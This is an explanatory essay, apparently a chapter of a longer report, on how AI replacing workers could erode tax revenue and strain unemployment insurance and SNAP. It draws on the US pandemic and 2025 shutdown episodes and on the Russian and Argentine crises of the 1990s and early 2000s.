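Individual income tax and payroll taxes brought in 84% of US federal revenue in 2024, according to *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a RAND study (Price and Suresh, 2026). Labour's share was lower than that, because people also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains and business profits. In Germany, taxes on labour, including social security contributions, made up 56.5% of tax revenue in 2023, the second-highest share in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Mind the Gap Report*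 (2025). German taxes came to 39% of national output, so labour taxes were about 22%.

When AI replaces a worker, part of the wage becomes profit, which governments usually tax less. The top US federal rates are 37% on wages, 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Profit that quickly reaches a rich shareholder is taxed about as much as top wages, because the government takes 21 cents of each dollar and then 23.8% of the remaining 79 cents, for a total of 39.8 cents. But shareholders can delay the second tax for decades by not selling, and much of the wealth is held in retirement accounts and endowments that are largely sheltered from it.

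Economic growth could make up for the tax revenue lost in a moderate shift from wages to profits. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 20%. If labour's share of output falls from 60% to 50%, revenue falls from 26% to 25% of output, and 4% growth in output makes up the loss. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that the tax base would erode only if the labour share fell dramatically for many years. The think tank considers that unlikely because it expects displaced workers to find other jobs.

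Price and Suresh worry more about the case where the profits never appear. If competition drives the price of AI services down to what they cost to run, customers pay less, but the government has no wage and little profit to tax.

Faster growth also helps public budgets less than its supporters might expect. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider a benign scenario in which AI raises productivity growth by half a percentage point a year and nobody loses work. After 30 years, US federal debt is 136% of output, compared with 175% without the added growth. Only two points of that 39-point improvement come from higher revenue relative to output, while 30 come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, partly because pensions already being paid rise with prices rather than wages. The budget therefore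 improves mainly because people who depend on public spending fall behind everyone else, which voters may not accept.

### Ten million more unemployed people

The table estimates the direct cost to public budgets if ten million Americans who each earned $65,000 lost their jobs and spent a year out of work. It uses rough assumptions about pay and about how many people claim benefits. SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, is the main US food benefit, which recipients get monthly on a card. Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes.

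| | Assumption | Cost over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Lost payroll tax | 15.3% of pay, including the employer's half | $99 billion |
| Lost federal income tax | About $5,600 each | $56 billion |
| Unemployment benefit | Half of them draw $450 a week for 20 weeks | $45 billion |
| SNAP | Eight million people in their households get $190 a month | $18 billion |
| Medicaid | Four million adults at $6,000 each | $24 billion |

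The total is about $240 billion, or 0.7% of US output, and the federal government could borrow that much. But the households lose $650 billion in pay, and unemployment benefits and SNAP together replace only about a tenth of it.

If all $650 billion became corporate profit, a 21% tax would bring in about $137 billion, close to the $155 billion lost in taxes on wages. In practice, firms would spend some of the money on AI and deduct the cost. Price and Suresh conclude that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match what the government collects from labour.

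The cost to the government also depends on who loses work. A single person earning $180,000 accounts for about $59,500 a year in federal income and payroll taxes, nearly four times as much as someone earning $65,000. If AI mainly displaces well-paid office workers, tax revenue falls much faster than employment.

States generally have to balance their operating budgets, so they have less room to borrow than the federal government. They also pay regular unemployment benefits, from funds that employers fill through a separate payroll tax. In the median state, employers owe this tax on only the first $14,000 of each worker's pay, and the federal minimum is $7,000, according to the Economic Policy Institute (EPI). An employer in the median state therefore owes no more on a $180,000 job than on a $14,000 one. A state whose fund runs out of money can borrow from the federal government, but employers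 usually repay the loan through higher payroll taxes, which make people more expensive to employ just when firms are comparing them with AI.

### What a laid-off worker can claim

US unemployment insurance originally aimed to replace half a worker's wages, and states historically paid it for up to 26 weeks. Many states now replace 30% or less, and Arkansas, Florida and North Carolina stop after 12 weeks, according to Fortune. Florida pays at most $275 a week, or $3,300 in total, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*.

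The average household described earlier needs $3,386 a month for essentials after its quick cuts. If it has $5,000 in savings and its only earner loses a $65,000 job, the benefit rules greatly affect how long it can pay its bills.

| Unemployment benefit | Amount per month | Essentials covered for |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 6 weeks |
| Florida's maximum, for 12 weeks | $1,191 | 10 weeks |
| Half of former pay, for 26 weeks | $2,706 | 27 weeks |

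Germany pays unemployed workers 60% of their former take-home pay, or 67% if they are parents, normally for up to a year. People who are still out of work after that can get means-tested support.

Many Americans would be in the table's top row. Unemployment insurance generally excludes the self-employed (about 16.5 million people in 2025) and people without roughly a year of sufficient earnings, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. The earnings rule excludes most new graduates, and the clearest signs of harm from AI so far are among young people. Many people couldn't wait long for Congress to change the rules. In a 2025 Federal Reserve survey, 37% of adults said they couldn't cover a $400 expense with cash or its equivalent.

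### Health cover, rent and utilities

Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer. After a layoff they can usually keep the same plan for up to 18 months, but they have to pay the employer's share too, plus a fee of up to 2%. The average employer plan for a family cost $26,993 in 2025, according to the health research organisation KFF. Keeping that plan would cost about $2,300 a month, almost twice Florida's maximum unemployment benefit.

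Medicaid is the alternative for people with very little income. But in Florida, Texas and several other states, adults without children generally can't get it however poor they are, and federal subsidies for private insurance start only at the poverty line. The budget law that Congress passed in July 2025 makes states with broader Medicaid rules require many adults to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, starting in January 2027. In Germany, the employment agency pays jobless workers' health insurance contributions while they draw unemployment benefit.

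People who lose their wages have even less leeway on rent. Only about one in four low-income renters who qualify for federal rental help receive it, because Congress limits the budget. In some states, a landlord can begin eviction within days of a missed payment. Households often have more time to pay utility bills, since many states ban disconnections in winter, but the unpaid balance keeps growing.

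### Spring 2020: mass unemployment with large transfers

US unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020, up from 3.5% in February. Weekly new claims for unemployment benefits had jumped from 211,000 to 6.6 million, as Evermore (2026) recounts in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t*. Yet the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) found that 10.5% of households were food insecure in 2020, the same share as in 2019.

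Congress had expanded unemployment benefits within weeks. It included the self-employed and others who normally get nothing, let people claim for longer, and added $600 a week to every payment. In Florida, the maximum weekly benefit rose from $275 to $875. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra (2020) estimated that about three quarters of eligible workers could receive more from benefits than they had earned. Over a year and a half, 53 million people received $850 billion, an average of about $16,000 each. Most adults also got a $1,200 payment, SNAP households received extra benefits, and the government temporarily banned many evictions.

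Some groups did worse than the average. Food insecurity rose from 13.6% to 14.8% among households with children, and from 19.1% to 21.7% among Black households. State rules also still affected who received unemployment benefits. Equitable Growth reports that the share of unemployed people receiving them rose to as much as 88% nationally but was only 25% in Florida, where more than a fifth of claimants used up their benefits in 2020.

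Even the successful programmes nearly failed. Evermore writes that nearly every state's computer system crashed in April 2020 and that criminals flooded the new schemes with false claims. The extra $600 expired in July. In December President Trump signed an extension hours before millions of people were due to lose their benefits, but payments still paused while states reprogrammed their systems.

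The response in 2020 shows that transfers can protect most households' food when a seventh of the workforce is unemployed, but Congress might not do the same for workers displaced by AI. The 2020 layoffs were sudden, the cause was obvious, and people expected it to pass. If AI displaced ten million people evenly over four years, that would add only about 48,000 unemployment claims a week to the 211,000 filed in a normal week, and there might never be a moment when Congress had to act.

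### November 2025: full shops and no food benefit

The opposite happened during the federal shutdown of October and November 2025, when unemployment was low but the government failed to pay SNAP benefits on time for the first time in the programme's history. About 42 million people depended on them. Courts ordered payment, the administration appealed, and some states restarted benefits on their own. California began on 6 November and New York's first payments arrived on 9 November, but many states didn't pay in full until 18 November.

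Propel's *Lasting impact* gives the most detailed account of what households did. The company, which makes an app for SNAP recipients, surveyed more than 8,900 households between 31 October and 4 December. As benefits lapsed, 72% said they didn't have enough food or money to meet basic needs. That fell to 49% after the payments arrived, so the delay accounts for roughly 23 of the 72 points, and the rest is hardship that SNAP doesn't remove. Depending on the week, between 40% and 51% had skipped meals in the past month, and between 34% and 41% had put off essential bills. Up to 47% had visited a food pantry, compared with 32% in August. Users who answer an app's survey may be worse off than other recipients, but that is less likely to explain the change over time.

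Gosliner, Tan and colleagues (2025) saw the same fear at food pantries in California. For *November 2025 SNAP Benefit Disruption*, they sent observers to 12 distribution sites between 8 and 17 November. At five sites, people began queuing between 3:30 and 6 in the morning. Most sites were about 5% to 25% busier than usual. Three sites ran out of food, but staff sent nobody away empty-handed.

The sites had volunteered, and California had already restarted payments when the visits began, so the visits probably missed the worst days. But one Boston pantry told people to wait two weeks for food (Smith, 2025, *As millions of Americans struggle with SNAP lapses, food banks are swamped*). In New York City, about a fifth of pantries turned people away because they had run out of food (Cather, *Assessing the Impact of the 2025 SNAP Interruption on Food Access*).

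Food banks are too small to replace SNAP, which provides roughly nine times as much food as all the country's nonprofit food banks. If they increased their output by a quarter, the extra food would replace less than 3% of what SNAP provides. Emergency money from the states was also small by comparison. California committed $80 million, which would have covered a little over two days of benefits for its 5.5 million recipients, who normally get about $190 each a month, or around $1 billion in total.

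#### How much less people bought

Numerator's *SNAP Spending in 2026*, which tracks purchases, reports that weekly grocery spending by SNAP households fell by 10%, from $233 in the week of 5 October to $210 by 26 October. October's benefits had arrived as normal, so these households cut back before they had missed any money. Their spending levelled off in early November and later recovered.

Cather writes that some New York shops reported sales drops of 20% to 25%. A 10% cut in spending by SNAP households can't explain that, since even a shop with no other customers would lose only 10% of its sales. Cather gives no sample for the figure and attributes it partly to weaker local business, so it deserves less weight than Numerator's. But they could both be right. Numerator averages households across the country and counts what they bought at any shop, with cash and cards as well as benefits.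 A corner shop in a poor neighbourhood relies far more on the days just after benefits arrive. If half its sales in early November normally come from SNAP cards, and customers find other money for half of those purchases, its sales fall by 25% until the payments come. Some customers also changed where they shopped, and visits by SNAP households to 7-Eleven fell 18% in a month.

### When a benefit shrinks for good

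A two-week delay is weak evidence of what a lasting cut would do, because people can borrow or postpone bills if they expect the money to come. The end of SNAP's pandemic supplements, known as emergency allotments, is more informative. Some states stopped paying them in 2021 and 2022 while others continued, so economists could compare the two. After January 2021, the supplement was worth at least $95 a month to every household.

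Huang, Valizadeh and Bryant (2025), in *Estimating the Impact of Emergency Allotment Expiration on Grocery Spending Patterns*, used receipts from SNAP households and found that grocery spending fell by 14.6%, or $30.57 a month, after the emergency allotments expired. People living alone cut their spending by 33%, and four-person households by about 10%. Households cut back on fresh food, stored food and treats by almost the same proportion.

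*How did consumers change their grocery spending* (Martinchek, Hernandez‐Lepe and colleagues, 2025) studied the same policy with different purchase data and found a fall of only 4.6%. The two percentages are hard to compare because Huang and colleagues' data may miss many purchases, which would make their percentage unreliable. Their figures imply that a household spent only about $210 a month on groceries before the cut, while Numerator, which supplied their receipts, now estimates that SNAP households spend more than that in a week.

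Both results suggest that households covered most of the loss in other ways. A family that lost at least $95 and spent $31 less on groceries replaced at least about two thirds of the money. Some of it came from borrowing. Martinchek and colleagues found that households put 24.1% more of their grocery bills on credit cards. A displaced worker who has already borrowed to pay the rent has less credit left for food.

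### SNAP cuts in 2026

SNAP normally grows when people lose work. After the financial crisis, it expanded from about 28 million people in 2008 to nearly 48 million in 2013. It is now shrinking while unemployment is low. Between July 2025 and August 2026, the number of recipients fell by 5.7 million, or nearly 14%, to 35.9 million, the lowest in 17 years, according to *SNAP tracker map shows states where most people lost food assistance* (Blake, 2026). The number in Arizona fell by 43%.

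The July 2025 budget law caused much of the decline. It extended work requirements to people up to age 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. The Congressional Budget Office had expected about 2.4 million people to lose benefits in an average month. CBPP's *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026) points out that the losses are already more than twice that and include many children, older people and people with disabilities whom the new rules don't target. Some states now check incomes more often, and eligible people can lose benefits by missing a deadline. A rule the administration proposed in November could end eligibility for about 6.3 million more people by 2029, according to PBS News' *Trump administration plans to make it harder to get grocery assistance* (2026).

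Work requirements are a particular problem if AI makes work scarce. Once unemployment benefit ends, an adult who falls under the rules can generally receive SNAP for only three months in three years without working, training or volunteering for 80 hours a month. Looking for a job doesn't count on its own. In Florida, both benefits would end about six months after a layoff. States could previously suspend the limit wherever jobs were short, but most can now do so only in areas with unemployment above 10%. Unemployment could double from its June 2026 rate of 4.2% without reaching that level.

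From October 2027, states that make too many payment errors must also cover between 5% and 15% of their SNAP benefits, which the federal government has always paid in full. In a recession, such a state would owe more for SNAP while its tax revenue fell, and it could save money by enrolling fewer people.

#### Fewer groceries sold

Americans have been buying less food in shops since the stricter rules took effect in February 2026. The figures below, from FoodNavigator's *Grocery volume declines deepen as SNAP cuts reshape shopper behavior*, compare the quantity sold each month with the quantity sold in the same month of 2025.

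| February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0% | −0.4% | −2.2% | −1.9% | −1.8% |

The drop in SNAP benefits is probably not the main cause, although the timing fits. The research firm Circana expects SNAP spending to fall by $10 billion in 2026. Americans spend more than $1 trillion a year on groceries, so this drop would reduce sales by less than 1% even if households replaced none of the lost benefits. Grocery prices also rose by 2% to 3%, and volumes had started to slip in mid-2025.

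### Hunger without an official measure

USDA cancelled the survey behind the 2020 result in September 2025, calling it redundant, costly and politicised. For 30 years, the Census Bureau had used it to ask tens of thousands of households whether they had skipped meals or gone hungry for lack of money. The last report showed that 18.3 million households (13.7%) were food insecure in 2024, including 7.2 million whose members ate less or had disrupted meals, according to Bread for the World's *The Case for Restoring Household Food Security Data* (2026).

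No comparable national figure therefore exists for the November 2025 delay or the cuts that followed. The Urban Institute and the University of Southern California run smaller surveys, and Maine plans its own report by early 2027. Researchers told Douglas (2026), in *Analysis-Trump cut to food security survey could make measuring US hunger harder*, that none of these can replace the old series, especially for children. Members of Congress have introduced bills to restore the survey. Unless one passes, a rise in hunger from AI displacement would appear first in pantry queues and purchase data, which are available quickly but measure need poorly.

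### Countries with thinner safety nets

The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that only about one in six of the world's unemployed people received an unemployment benefit. The risk to people's access to food is greatest where few unemployed people receive benefits and the country also relies on income from work that AI can do and imports much of its food.

The Philippines fits that description better than most countries. Call centres and other outsourced services employed about 1.8 million people there in 2024 and earned about $38 billion, or 8% of national output, by the industry's own count. Filipinos abroad sent home a similar amount. The country was also the world's largest rice importer that year. A laid-off worker who has paid into the state insurance scheme can claim half of their insured salary for at most two months.

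If an American bank replaced a Manila call centre with AI, the Philippines would lose the wages and the taxes on them, while any profit would go to the bank or the AI company, where the Philippines mostly couldn't tax it. The country would also earn fewer dollars. It could still afford its rice imports, which cost a small fraction of what outsourcing earns, but the peso would probably weaken. If the peso lost a fifth of its value, imported rice would cost 25% more in pesos. Displaced workers would then face falling incomes and rising food prices together, as labourers did in Bengal, and so would neighbours who had never worked in a call centre. Job loss from AI can therefore raise food prices in an importing country even when world prices don't change. This is only a risk so far, because the Philippine outsourcing industry was still adding jobs in 2025.

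Remittances expose other countries to AI-driven job loss less directly. They equal nearly half of national output in Tajikistan and at least a quarter in Nepal. Most of the migrants who send this money build, drive, clean or care for people, and AI has replaced few of them. But they would suffer if the countries where they work went into a slump. When Russia's economy slumped in 2015 and the rouble fell, remittances to Tajikistan dropped by roughly a third in dollars.

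India exports more outsourced services than the Philippines but is better protected against hunger, because it grows most of its own grain and the government gives about 800 million people 5 kg of free grain each per month. But the ration provides only about 590 calories a day, and a software tester who loses a well-paid job may not be on the list of recipients.

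## How households ate when wages stopped arriving: Russia and Argentina

Millions of households in Russia in the 1990s and in Argentina in 2001 and 2002 could not rely on wages and benefits. Most people in both countries lived in towns, and the shops had food. Neither country had a famine, but many people ate worse and some went hungry.

### Russian firms that traded without money

In January 1992 the Russian government lifted controls on most prices. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold that year, which wiped out people's savings and the cash firms needed to operate. By official figures, output fell by about 40% between 1991 and 1998, though some economists think the actual fall was smaller. About a quarter of jobs had disappeared since 1990.

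The sociologist Simon Clarke, in *The household in a non-monetary market economy*, describes how Russian firms kept trading without cash. A factory could get steel only if the supplier agreed to wait for payment or take goods in exchange. From the end of 1993 the government kept credit tight to bring inflation down, which pushed more firms into barter. The tax authorities also had first claim on money in a firm's bank account, so firms avoided keeping any there. The government then ran short of revenue and fell behind on the wages and benefits it owed. By 1998 barter made up about half of industrial firms' sales, according to surveys by the Russian Economic Barometer.

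Households couldn't do the same because shops required cash. Adjusted for inflation, money income per person in the late 1990s was about half its 1985 level. Food's share of consumer spending rose from 31.5% in 1990 to 51.4% in 1998, and the poorest tenth of households spent 17% of their money income on bread alone.

### Unpaid wages and payment in goods

Wage arrears are overdue wages. In late 1998, 64% of Russian employees said their employer owed them money, and 31% had received nothing the previous month. Those with arrears were owed about four months' pay on average.

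Yet wage arrears explain only a small part of the fall in incomes. At their peak in September 1998, after building up for three years, they came to less than 3% of a year's output. In August 1998, one of the worst months, unpaid wages cost households about 5% of their money income, while a burst of inflation cut the value of that income by more than a quarter. Worker surveys suggest that far more pay went unpaid each month than firms reported, but Clarke considers the figures for total wage debt more plausible. Unlike inflation, which made almost everyone poorer, arrears left particular households with no money at all.

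Some employers paid in goods, usually to settle old wage debts. These payments covered about 6% of the wage bill and reached only about 15% of unpaid workers. They were most common in places like the coal-mining city of Kemerovo, where 38% of employees received them. Other firms issued tokens for company shops, and workers complained that these shops charged too much for poor goods.

Pensions were more reliable by then. The government paid off most pension arrears in late 1997, and in some company towns pensions were almost the only source of cash. An unemployed worker who lived with a retired parent could have a steadier income than a working-age family with two jobs but no pay.

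### Who had a garden, and who had help

Russia's official household budget survey found that home-grown food made up 40% of what rural families ate, by value, but only 8% of what urban families ate. In Moscow and St Petersburg the share was close to zero. Other official statistics suggested that Russians had gone back to growing their own food, with household plots supplying 90% of the potatoes and 80% of the fruit and vegetables people ate in 1998, but these figures combined family gardens with small farms that sold their produce.

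The people who most needed this food often grew the least. The richest tenth of households grew six times as much per person as the poorest tenth. In a 1998 survey of four cities, workers with unpaid wages or on forced leave were no more likely than others to grow food. Growing food requires land, tools, bus fares, good health and free time. Families in Kemerovo grew about two thirds of their potatoes, but everything they grew saved them just over 1% of what they spent on food.

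The United Nations' food agency, FAO, considers gardens more important, citing a survey of almost 3,000 mostly poor households in 11 regions in the winter of 2000–01.

| Where people lived | Had a plot | Ate less than they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Regional capitals | 46% | 53% |
| Other towns | 71% | 36% |
| Countryside | 89% | 26% |

Among households with hardly any cash income, the plot was worth more than seven times the cash. This seems to contradict Clarke, but a survey that selects people for low cash income will include rural families who live well enough from their land. FAO also thinks the official survey he relied on missed some home-grown food, so 8% may be too low for towns. The sample doesn't represent all of Russia, and the table probably overstates how many people ate too little. It also shows that food shortfalls were most common where people had the fewest plots, which is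 easier to believe.

Rural households also sold part of what they grew. O'Brien, Wegren and Patsiorkovski found that these households got both food and money from their plots during the 1990s. People without plots lacked this food and income, and *Food security and nutrition in the Russian Federation* lists them and the unemployed among those who could no longer afford a healthy diet.

Relatives and friends helped many households, though not mainly the poorest. Two thirds of households in the four-city survey gave or received help, which was typically worth about 6% of the recipient's money income. Richer households received more than poorer ones because people tended to help those who could return the favour. But workers who had been laid off or were waiting for wages received more food than others. Some of them probably earned it, since people who worked on someone else's plot received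 more than twice as much food as those who didn't. Someone who might never work again would find it harder to keep up such exchanges.

### Stable weights and hungry pensioners

In *The Effect of Economic Crises on Nutritional Status*, Stillman and Thomas (2004) used a survey that returned to the same Russian homes between 1994 and 2000. They studied about 9,500 people, leaving out rural households. Interviewers asked what each person had eaten in the past day and measured their height and weight. Between 1996 and 1998, spending on food fell by 19% per person after inflation, but calorie intake and adults' weight hardly changed.

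People maintained their calorie intake by eating cheaper food. They bought about the same quantity of bread, other starches and dairy products for less money, and almost halved the quantity of fruit and vegetables they bought. They also got less of their energy from fat. As in the United States in the 1930s, spending on food fell much further than the amount people ate. The study's estimates imply that a temporary 20% fall in a household's total spending reduced calorie intake by only about 1%.

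Surveys of pensioners by the aid agency CARE were much bleaker. In spring 1992, the median pension in Moscow, Ekaterinburg and the Armenian capital Yerevan ranged from 348 to 448 roubles a month, according to CDC's *Nutritional Needs Surveys Among the Elderly*. The World Bank estimated that a minimal diet in Russia cost 522 roubles. Later that year, about half of the Russian pensioners CARE surveyed said they had lost 5 kg in six months.

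| | Pensioner surveys | Stillman and Thomas |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1992 | 1994–2000 |
| People | Pensioners in selected cities | Town dwellers of all ages |
| Evidence on weight | People reported their own weight loss | Trained staff measured weight |
| Finding | About half reported losing 5 kg | Adults' weight almost unchanged |

Both findings can be true. The pensioners lived through the worst inflation on fixed incomes, and the later survey started after that shock. Many Russians were also overweight beforehand. Doctors often assess weight with the body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Below 18.5 is underweight and above 25 is overweight. A woman 1.60 m tall who went from 75 kg to 70 kg would see her index fall from 29.3 to 27.3, so she could have gone hungry for months and still be overweight. Losing 5 kg of fat in six months takes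 a shortfall of roughly 210 calories a day, or two to three slices of bread.

The pensioners may also have overestimated how much weight they had lost. A US Institute of Medicine committee that met in 1994 doubted the reported amounts, noting that pensioners' average body mass index wasn't low. It found little sign of widespread malnutrition in Russia in 1992, though it warned that the surveys might have missed those most at risk. In a national survey of people over 60, none of those who were underweight in 1992 had lost more than 3 kg by 1993. The committee still accepted that many pensioners felt they couldn't count on getting enough food.

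Children may have suffered lasting harm even though adult weights stayed stable. *Mortality in Russia Since the Fall of the Soviet Union* (Brainerd, 2021) cites research showing that people born at the start of the transition from communism grew up to be over a centimetre shorter than those born just before or after. Likely causes include poor food, inadequate medical care and stress on mothers.

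Armenia suffered more measurable malnutrition than Russia because a blockade restricted its supplies, while Russian shops still had cheaper food that households could switch to. According to the CDC, the share of Armenian children who were dangerously thin for their height rose from less than 1% to 5.3% in the second half of 1992.

### Why so many Russians died

Life expectancy for Russian men fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 in 1994. Brainerd and Cutler's *Autopsy on an Empire* (2005) found little evidence that hunger caused the fall. Famines usually hit infants and old people hardest, but Russian death rates rose most among people of working age. By Brainerd's later figures, the death rate for men aged 40 to 44 rose by 116%, compared with 15% for men aged 80 to 84. The share of Russians who were underweight didn't rise. Men in households that were poor or had sold possessions to buy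 food were not clearly more likely to die than other men of similar age, income and health.

Heavy drinking is a better explanation for the extra deaths. The price of alcohol fell by 58% relative to other prices between December 1990 and December 1994, and consumption rose sharply. Brainerd and Cutler compared changes across former communist countries and among individual Russians. They attribute about a quarter of the extra deaths to alcohol and another quarter to stress, especially the fear of a very low income. Russia's minimum wage, which also set the level of many benefits in the region, fell from about a third of the average wage to less than 6%. Poland and Hungary kept theirs much higher and avoided a prolonged rise in deaths.

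The estimate is less certain for stress than for alcohol, because stress is hard to measure and the comparison covers few countries. About half of the increase in deaths remains unexplained. The drop in fruit and vegetable consumption could account for 28% of the rise in deaths from heart disease and strokes between 1992 and 1994, but for very little of the increase in deaths over the whole decade.

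Researchers also disagree about why people drank more. *The Gorbachev anti-alcohol campaign and Russia's mortality crisis* attributes a large share of the deaths to the end of a campaign that restricted alcohol from 1985 to 1988. Some heavy drinkers whose lives the campaign had prolonged died in the early 1990s. *Did alcohol policy really cause the postsocialist mortality crisis?* challenges this account and points to research linking job loss and economic upheaval to deaths, both directly and through drinking. Both explanations can be true, since cheap alcohol does more damage when many people are under strain. Job loss could therefore shorten lives even where everyone has enough food.

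### Argentina runs short of cash

Argentina is one of the world's largest exporters of grain, soya and beef. A recession that began in 1998 had raised unemployment to 18% by October 2001. On 1 December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week, then worth $250, to stop people emptying the banks. Account holders could still pay by card or cheque, but street traders, cleaners and casual builders depended on customers who paid in cash. Later that month crowds looted supermarkets, dozens of people died in the unrest and the president resigned. *Food crisis and global crisis* (Teubal and Palmisano, 2013) connects the looting to long-standing conditions that left large parts of the population hungry.

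In January 2002 Argentina's government ended the peso's fixed exchange rate with the dollar, and the peso lost more than 70% of its value within months. Output fell by 11% that year, and unemployment reached 21.5% in May. The share of city dwellers whose household income couldn't cover a basic food basket rose from about 12% in May 2001 to 27.5% in October 2002.

When the peso lost value, food became more expensive in Argentina even though the country exported it, because local buyers had to match what farmers could earn abroad. For example, if wheat sells abroad for $100 a tonne, an Argentine miller pays about 100 pesos when a dollar costs one peso, and about 350 pesos when a dollar costs 3.5. A 20% export tax would reduce the farmer's earnings from exporting to 280 pesos, which would also lower the price at home. Argentina introduced export taxes in 2002, but food prices still rose by more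 than half that year, while most wages rose far less. In late 2002, newspapers reported that children in the northern province of Tucumán were dying of malnutrition.

The crisis also reached people who had never been poor. The World Bank's 2003 poverty assessment, *Argentina*, found that falling wages and frozen bank accounts had pushed many middle-class households into poverty. Families sent more members out to work and cut back on food. *The Argentine crisis and its impact on household welfare* (Fiszbein, Adúriz and Giovagnoli, 2003) found that such measures had limits. Relatives and neighbours can't help each other much when they all lose income at once.

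### The barter clubs and their private money

Many Argentines turned to barter clubs, which had started near Buenos Aires in 1995. Members met in halls and car parks to trade bread, cooked meals, clothes, haircuts and repairs. They paid with *créditos*, notes the clubs printed, so a hairdresser could buy bread without finding a baker who wanted a haircut. By common estimates, about 2.5 million people took part at the peak in 2002.

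The clubs created work for people who had skills but no customers with pesos. They had much more trouble supplying food. A member could bake bread for créditos, but she needed pesos to buy flour, oil and gas. As membership grew, many newcomers brought old clothes and wanted food in return.

A simple example shows how new members pushed up prices. Suppose a club's 100 members have 50 créditos each and together spend half of this money on 500 loaves, at 5 créditos a loaf. If 100 newcomers receive 50 créditos each and spend the same share on bread, but nobody bakes more, the price doubles to 10. Forged notes and the clubs' own printing added still more money. Food became scarce, members lost trust in the notes, and most clubs closed within about a year.

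Some provinces also printed their own money, with more success. From August 2001, the province of Buenos Aires paid its employees partly in *patacones*, small bonds that looked like banknotes. Supermarkets accepted them because they could use them to pay provincial taxes and some suppliers. Neither supermarkets nor their flour suppliers could use créditos this way. The national government exchanged the provincial notes for pesos in 2003.

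### Cash for unemployed heads of household

In 2002 the government began paying 150 pesos a month to unemployed heads of household with children. In return, recipients had to spend about 20 hours a week in community work, training or school. By 2003 the programme reached about 2 million people, or roughly one household in five. The payments cost

2 million × 150 pesos × 12 months = 3.6 billion pesos

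a year, or about 1% of output. By late 2002, 150 pesos bought less than half of a basic food basket for a family of four, so most families needed other income or food aid as well.

Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion (2004) compared participants with similar applicants who had not yet joined. They estimated that without the programme, another 10% of participants would have been too poor to afford basic food. The programme missed some eligible families and paid others who didn't qualify. About half of the participants would otherwise have been outside the labour force, so it was more a basic payment to poor families than a replacement for lost wages. It also gave people pesos they could spend in any shop, which may have drawn some participants away from the barter clubs.

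### What a displaced renter could rely on

An office worker who rents in a large city and loses her job to AI would have few of the protections that helped Russians.

| Protection | What it did in Russia | What the renter has |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Fed many rural families | Probably none |
| Relatives | Shared food and small sums | Some help, if they still have work |
| Housing | Stayed cheap, even for people behind on payments | Her largest bill, with a risk of eviction |
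| Employer | Kept many people on the books without full pay | No job, unless the firm moves her to other work |

Housing is probably the biggest difference between Russia then and the US. In late 1998, 38% of Russian households were behind on rent or utility bills, but few lost their homes. Most had lived in state flats and could take ownership of them for almost nothing. People living at the official subsistence level had about $35 a month each and paid about $2 of it for housing and utilities. Skipping three months of these bills saved only $6, about a week's food, so they were protected mainly by how little their homes cost. In the US, shelter, utilities and phone take more than a quarter of the average household's spending.

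Russian employers kept more people than they needed. Output fell further than employment, so output per worker dropped by about a fifth. A worker who kept her job might get part of her wage, be paid in goods, or get her back pay later. A firm that replaces a worker with AI usually saves her wage only if it ends her job or moves her to other work. A worker who lost her job would depend on unemployment benefit and food aid, if she qualified.

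Relatives could be more useful to her than they were to Argentines in 2002. If AI displaced people in only some occupations, a brother who worked as a nurse or electrician would still have a wage to share. Help would be harder to find if her relatives were all programmers, or if job losses spread to most kinds of work.

### Collapsing output and rising output

Output collapsed in Russia and fell sharply in Argentina, whereas automation normally increases it. A Russian factory that couldn't sell its goods often had no money for wages, but a company that replaces its staff with AI may have plenty of money, and the government can tax its profits or its owners. Argentina supported a fifth of its households with about 1% of its output, even though its economy had shrunk. A country with growing output could afford larger payments, though its government would still have to choose to make them.

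The Russian and Argentine crises also ended in a way that an AI transition might not. Russia's economy began growing again in 1999, and firms gradually paid off most of their wage debts. Argentina grew by more than 8% a year from 2003 to 2007, and unemployment fell below 10%. In both countries, firms needed workers again when sales recovered. If AI could do the extra work more cheaply, sales and output could recover without displaced workers earning wages again.

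## Whether an economy could grow without wage earners as customers

Many people doubt that firms could replace workers on a large scale for long, because laid-off workers make poor customers. They often cite Henry Ford, who in 1914 raised pay at his car factory to $5 a day, about double the going rate, supposedly so that his workers could afford his cars. Ford had a better reason to raise pay, because his workers kept quitting. Sales to them would not have covered the raise, which cost around $800 per worker a year, more than the full price of a Model T. Ford also had only about 14,000 workers and built over 200,000 cars that year, so they would have bought about 7% of the cars even if each had bought one.

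Firms as a group depend on wages, as the models of layoffs showed, but only while wage earners do most of the buying. The table shows how a hypothetical economy could grow as other buyers replace wage earners.

| Buyer | Now | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Households living on wages | 50 | 40 |
| Owners of firms, land and AI | 15 | 35 |
| Firms investing in data centres, power and machines | 20 | 50 |
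| Government | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 150 |

Output grows by about 4% a year, while households living on wages end up buying a fifth less. Sales fall at supermarkets and rise at companies that build power stations.

In a slump, interest rate cuts can revive sales, and firms can profit from rehiring. But in the table's economy, firms already sell everything they make, so lower rates would mostly raise prices or fund more data centres. Markets respond to what people can pay for, so firms lose no profit by ignoring households that have no money.

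Oil has allowed a small economy to grow with little dependence on local wage earners. Equatorial Guinea began exporting large amounts of oil in the 1990s, employing few local workers and selling mostly to foreign customers. Its output per person became one of the highest in Africa, yet in 2006 about three quarters of the population lived below the national poverty line.

### The comparison with horses

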